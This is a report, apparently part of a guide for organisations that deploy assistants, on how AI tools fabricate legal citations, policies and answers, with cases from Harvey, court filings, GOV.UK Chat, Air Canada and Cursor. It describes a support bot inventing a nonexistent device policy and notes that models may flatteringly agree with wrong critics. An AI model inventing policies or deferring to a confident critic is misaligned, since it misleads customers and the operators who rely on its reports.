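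The evidence for this incident is thin. The main account, *The Harvey episode shows how a specialist legal AI can produce* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), reproduces an analysis that ChatGPT-5.6 wrote from Sharma's post. ChatGPT checked the criticisms against the regulator's handbook and found most of them correct. But the post contained 15 pages of transcript and criticism without the guide itself, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. Harvey's concession adds little, because a model may agree with a confident critic even when the critic is wrong. Its explanation that it had put completeness ahead of accuracy is also weak evidence, because it couldn't inspect how it had produced the text.

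Harvey's later test results suggest that long tasks remain difficult for models. Hetzscholdt reports that models scoring about 90% on the company's ordinary benchmark seldom completed every step of a long legal task correctly. Claude Opus 5 did so in 11.7% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.5%. Any operator whose assistant writes long documents should check each claim, because a good average score is weak evidence that a whole document is free of errors.

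### Court filings with invented citations

Charlotin's database gives a rough count of cases in which material fabricated by an AI tool reached a judge. It listed 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly figure fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and stood at 117 partway through the fourth.

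The fall may be smaller than it looks, because some cases seem to enter the database late. The total was 1,598 on 9 June and rose by 736 over the next five and a half months, but the third and fourth quarters account for only 493 of those cases. The last three weeks of June can hardly account for the other 243, which is more than half of the second quarter's total. If Charlotin is still adding older cases, the figures for the latest quarters will grow too.

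Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers only legal decisions in cases where generative AI produced hallucinated content, usually fake citations, so it can't include inventions that nobody noticed. The count also can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Charlotin thinks the number of cases is fairly small, "all things considered".

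He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, but lawyers may also be checking more. Appellate courts now punish unverified citations with fines and referrals to the bar, as *Commit or Abstain?* describes. California's State Bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and Texas has proposed a similar rule. Either explanation would account for a falling count, so we can't tell from the count which is right.

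An invented case is also the easiest kind of error to catch, as David Howorth of the document software company Avvoka points out in the Law Gazette (2026), because a cited rule either exists or doesn't. A real case that doesn't support the argument takes longer to spot. The number of invented cases could therefore fall while lawyers cite just as many real cases that don't support their arguments.

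Users of professional tools still need to check the output. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the federal appeals court decision *United States v. Farris* as an example of the errors that tools with retrieval still make.

Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes another incident, in which eight court filings by lawyers for the insurer State Farm contained seven fake citations. The lawyer who had used the AI platform said she believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations internally, but neither was true. An operator can prevent this misunderstanding by having the program show beside each citation which checks it ran, or "not checked" if it ran none.

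### GOV.UK Chat

The British government's assistant, GOV.UK Chat, uses parts of all three patterns, and its operator has published more detail than most. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the assistant answers only from guidance on the GOV.UK website and cites the pages it uses. When the guidance covers only part of a question, it gives a partial answer. A model sorts requests and chooses a response strategy from a fixed set, so the assistant handles a greeting, a request for personal advice and a question about tax differently. One check can block a question before the model writes a reply, and another examines the finished reply.

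The agency reports on two public pilots in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in an app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest.

These are the operator's own figures, but its standard was demanding. Subject experts and automated tools assessed the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Many of the inaccurate answers covered only part of the question, so the other 10% is a mixture of omissions and false statements. The agency doesn't say how many were fabrications.

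The assistant now answers 88% of the questions that fall within its scope. If the 90% accuracy applies to those answers, about 79 of every 100 such questions get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. The unanswered questions matter as much as the inaccurate answers to anyone judging the service, because the guidance may answer some of them.

In the first pilot, the agency noticed that some people received no answer because of how they phrased their question, so it had the assistant ask a clarifying question when the original was ambiguous. This is a sensible use of escalation to the user, but the agency gives no answer rate from before the change, so the size of any improvement is unknown. The assistant still cannot escalate to staff, although some people wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal records. The agency is working on a way to transfer these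 people to an adviser.

User ratings hardly changed during the project. *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports that in late 2023 nearly 70% of users found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied, although accuracy was below the level the agency wanted. In the later app pilot, 73% found the answers useful and 64% were satisfied. The agency analysed only 45 survey responses from that pilot, and the percentages match 33 and 29 people out of 45. With so few responses, the true share who found the answers useful could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 84%. The ratings therefore can't confirm the gain in accuracy, and the experiments on refusals and invented answers suggest that satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy anyway.

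Making answers more accurate also made them somewhat slower. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and satisfaction rose when the agency simulated faster ones. Showing each answer as the model writes it would make the wait feel shorter, but the agency would first have to redesign some of its safety checks.

The assistant became available to all GOV.UK app users on 26 March 2026, without publicity. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions. In *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), the agency says the assistant performed at the same level as in the recent pilot, which is reassuring because pilots can attract unusually keen or patient users. The agency gives no separate accuracy figure for this period. It also says the assistant beats widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, but it does not publish the scores.

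### Two customer service failures

Two incidents show why an operator needs to know which check would have caught an error. In the first, a customer asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. That reply led to the 2024 ruling against the airline in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

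The chatbot's reply linked to the page with the correct policy, so adding a link to every answer would not have prevented the error. Checking whether the linked page supported the chatbot's claim would have prevented it, because the page contradicted the claim. The chatbot did not need to abstain, because the airline's policy gave a clear answer. The conversation took place in November 2022, so the chatbot may not have used a language model, but the same check would work on any automated reply.

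The second incident, in April 2025, involved Cursor, a programming tool with built-in AI. Some customers were logged out when they switched computers. When they asked why, a support bot told them about a nonexistent policy that limited each subscription to one device.

Here no document could have supported the claim. If Cursor had used source-pinning, requiring every statement about its policies to quote a current document, a program would have found no quotation and blocked the reply. Blocking the reply alone would have left the customers without an explanation, so the useful response was to escalate their messages to staff, who could investigate the logouts.

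When a tenant of the illustrative housing association reports something unexpected, such as a payment missing from their account, the association's assistant should therefore explain it only if a record or policy supports the explanation. Otherwise, a plausible explanation can hide a fault that staff need to fix.

Both conclusions are judgements made in hindsight. Neither company reran the conversations with the check in place, and a claim-support check sometimes passes a bad answer.

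### Separating the patterns from better models and search

Products usually change in several ways at once. The Government Digital Service credits its data scientists and better models for its rise from 76% to 90%. During the project it also improved the search, rewrote the instructions and added the checks. It says it measures every change, but its posts don't show how much each one contributed to the 14-point gain. The rise is therefore only weak evidence that any one pattern helped, though it is good evidence that the service as a whole improved.

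Better models probably explain part of such gains, but *Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, though both models are now out of date.

Search also has a large effect, and its quality matters. In the test of unemployment laws, both systems looked up the law before answering, but ordinary retrieval reached 66% accuracy and STARA 83% on the same kind of question. STARA keeps each provision's place in the legal code and adds the definitions and cross-references the provision depends on. The systems differed in other ways, so this preparation may not explain the whole 17-point gap. But the housing association could copy the method cheaply by storing each policy section with its definitions and any schedule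 it mentions.

Published research is unlikely to settle how well citations work any time soon. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that existing evaluations measure different tasks. An error rate for a research tool, a lawyer's preference between two answers and a score for spotting false citations can't be combined into one estimate.

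An operator can separate the effect of a new model from the effect of the checks in its own product by testing the old and new models on the same questions, each with and without the checks. The figures below are hypothetical counts of fabrications per 100 questions.

| | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 4 |
| New model | 5 | 2 |

In the table, the checks prevent six fabrications with the old model but only three with the new one, because the new model already avoids some of the same errors. If the association introduced the new model and the checks together, it would see fabrications fall from 10 to 2 and might wrongly credit the checks with preventing all eight.

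The association should record how many correct answers the checks block in the same four runs. If the checks block four correct answers per 100 questions with either model, they block fewer than one for each fabrication they prevent with the old model and more than one with the new. After an upgrade, a check that was clearly worth having last year may therefore be justified only with a higher error penalty, at least for low-stakes questions such as office hours.
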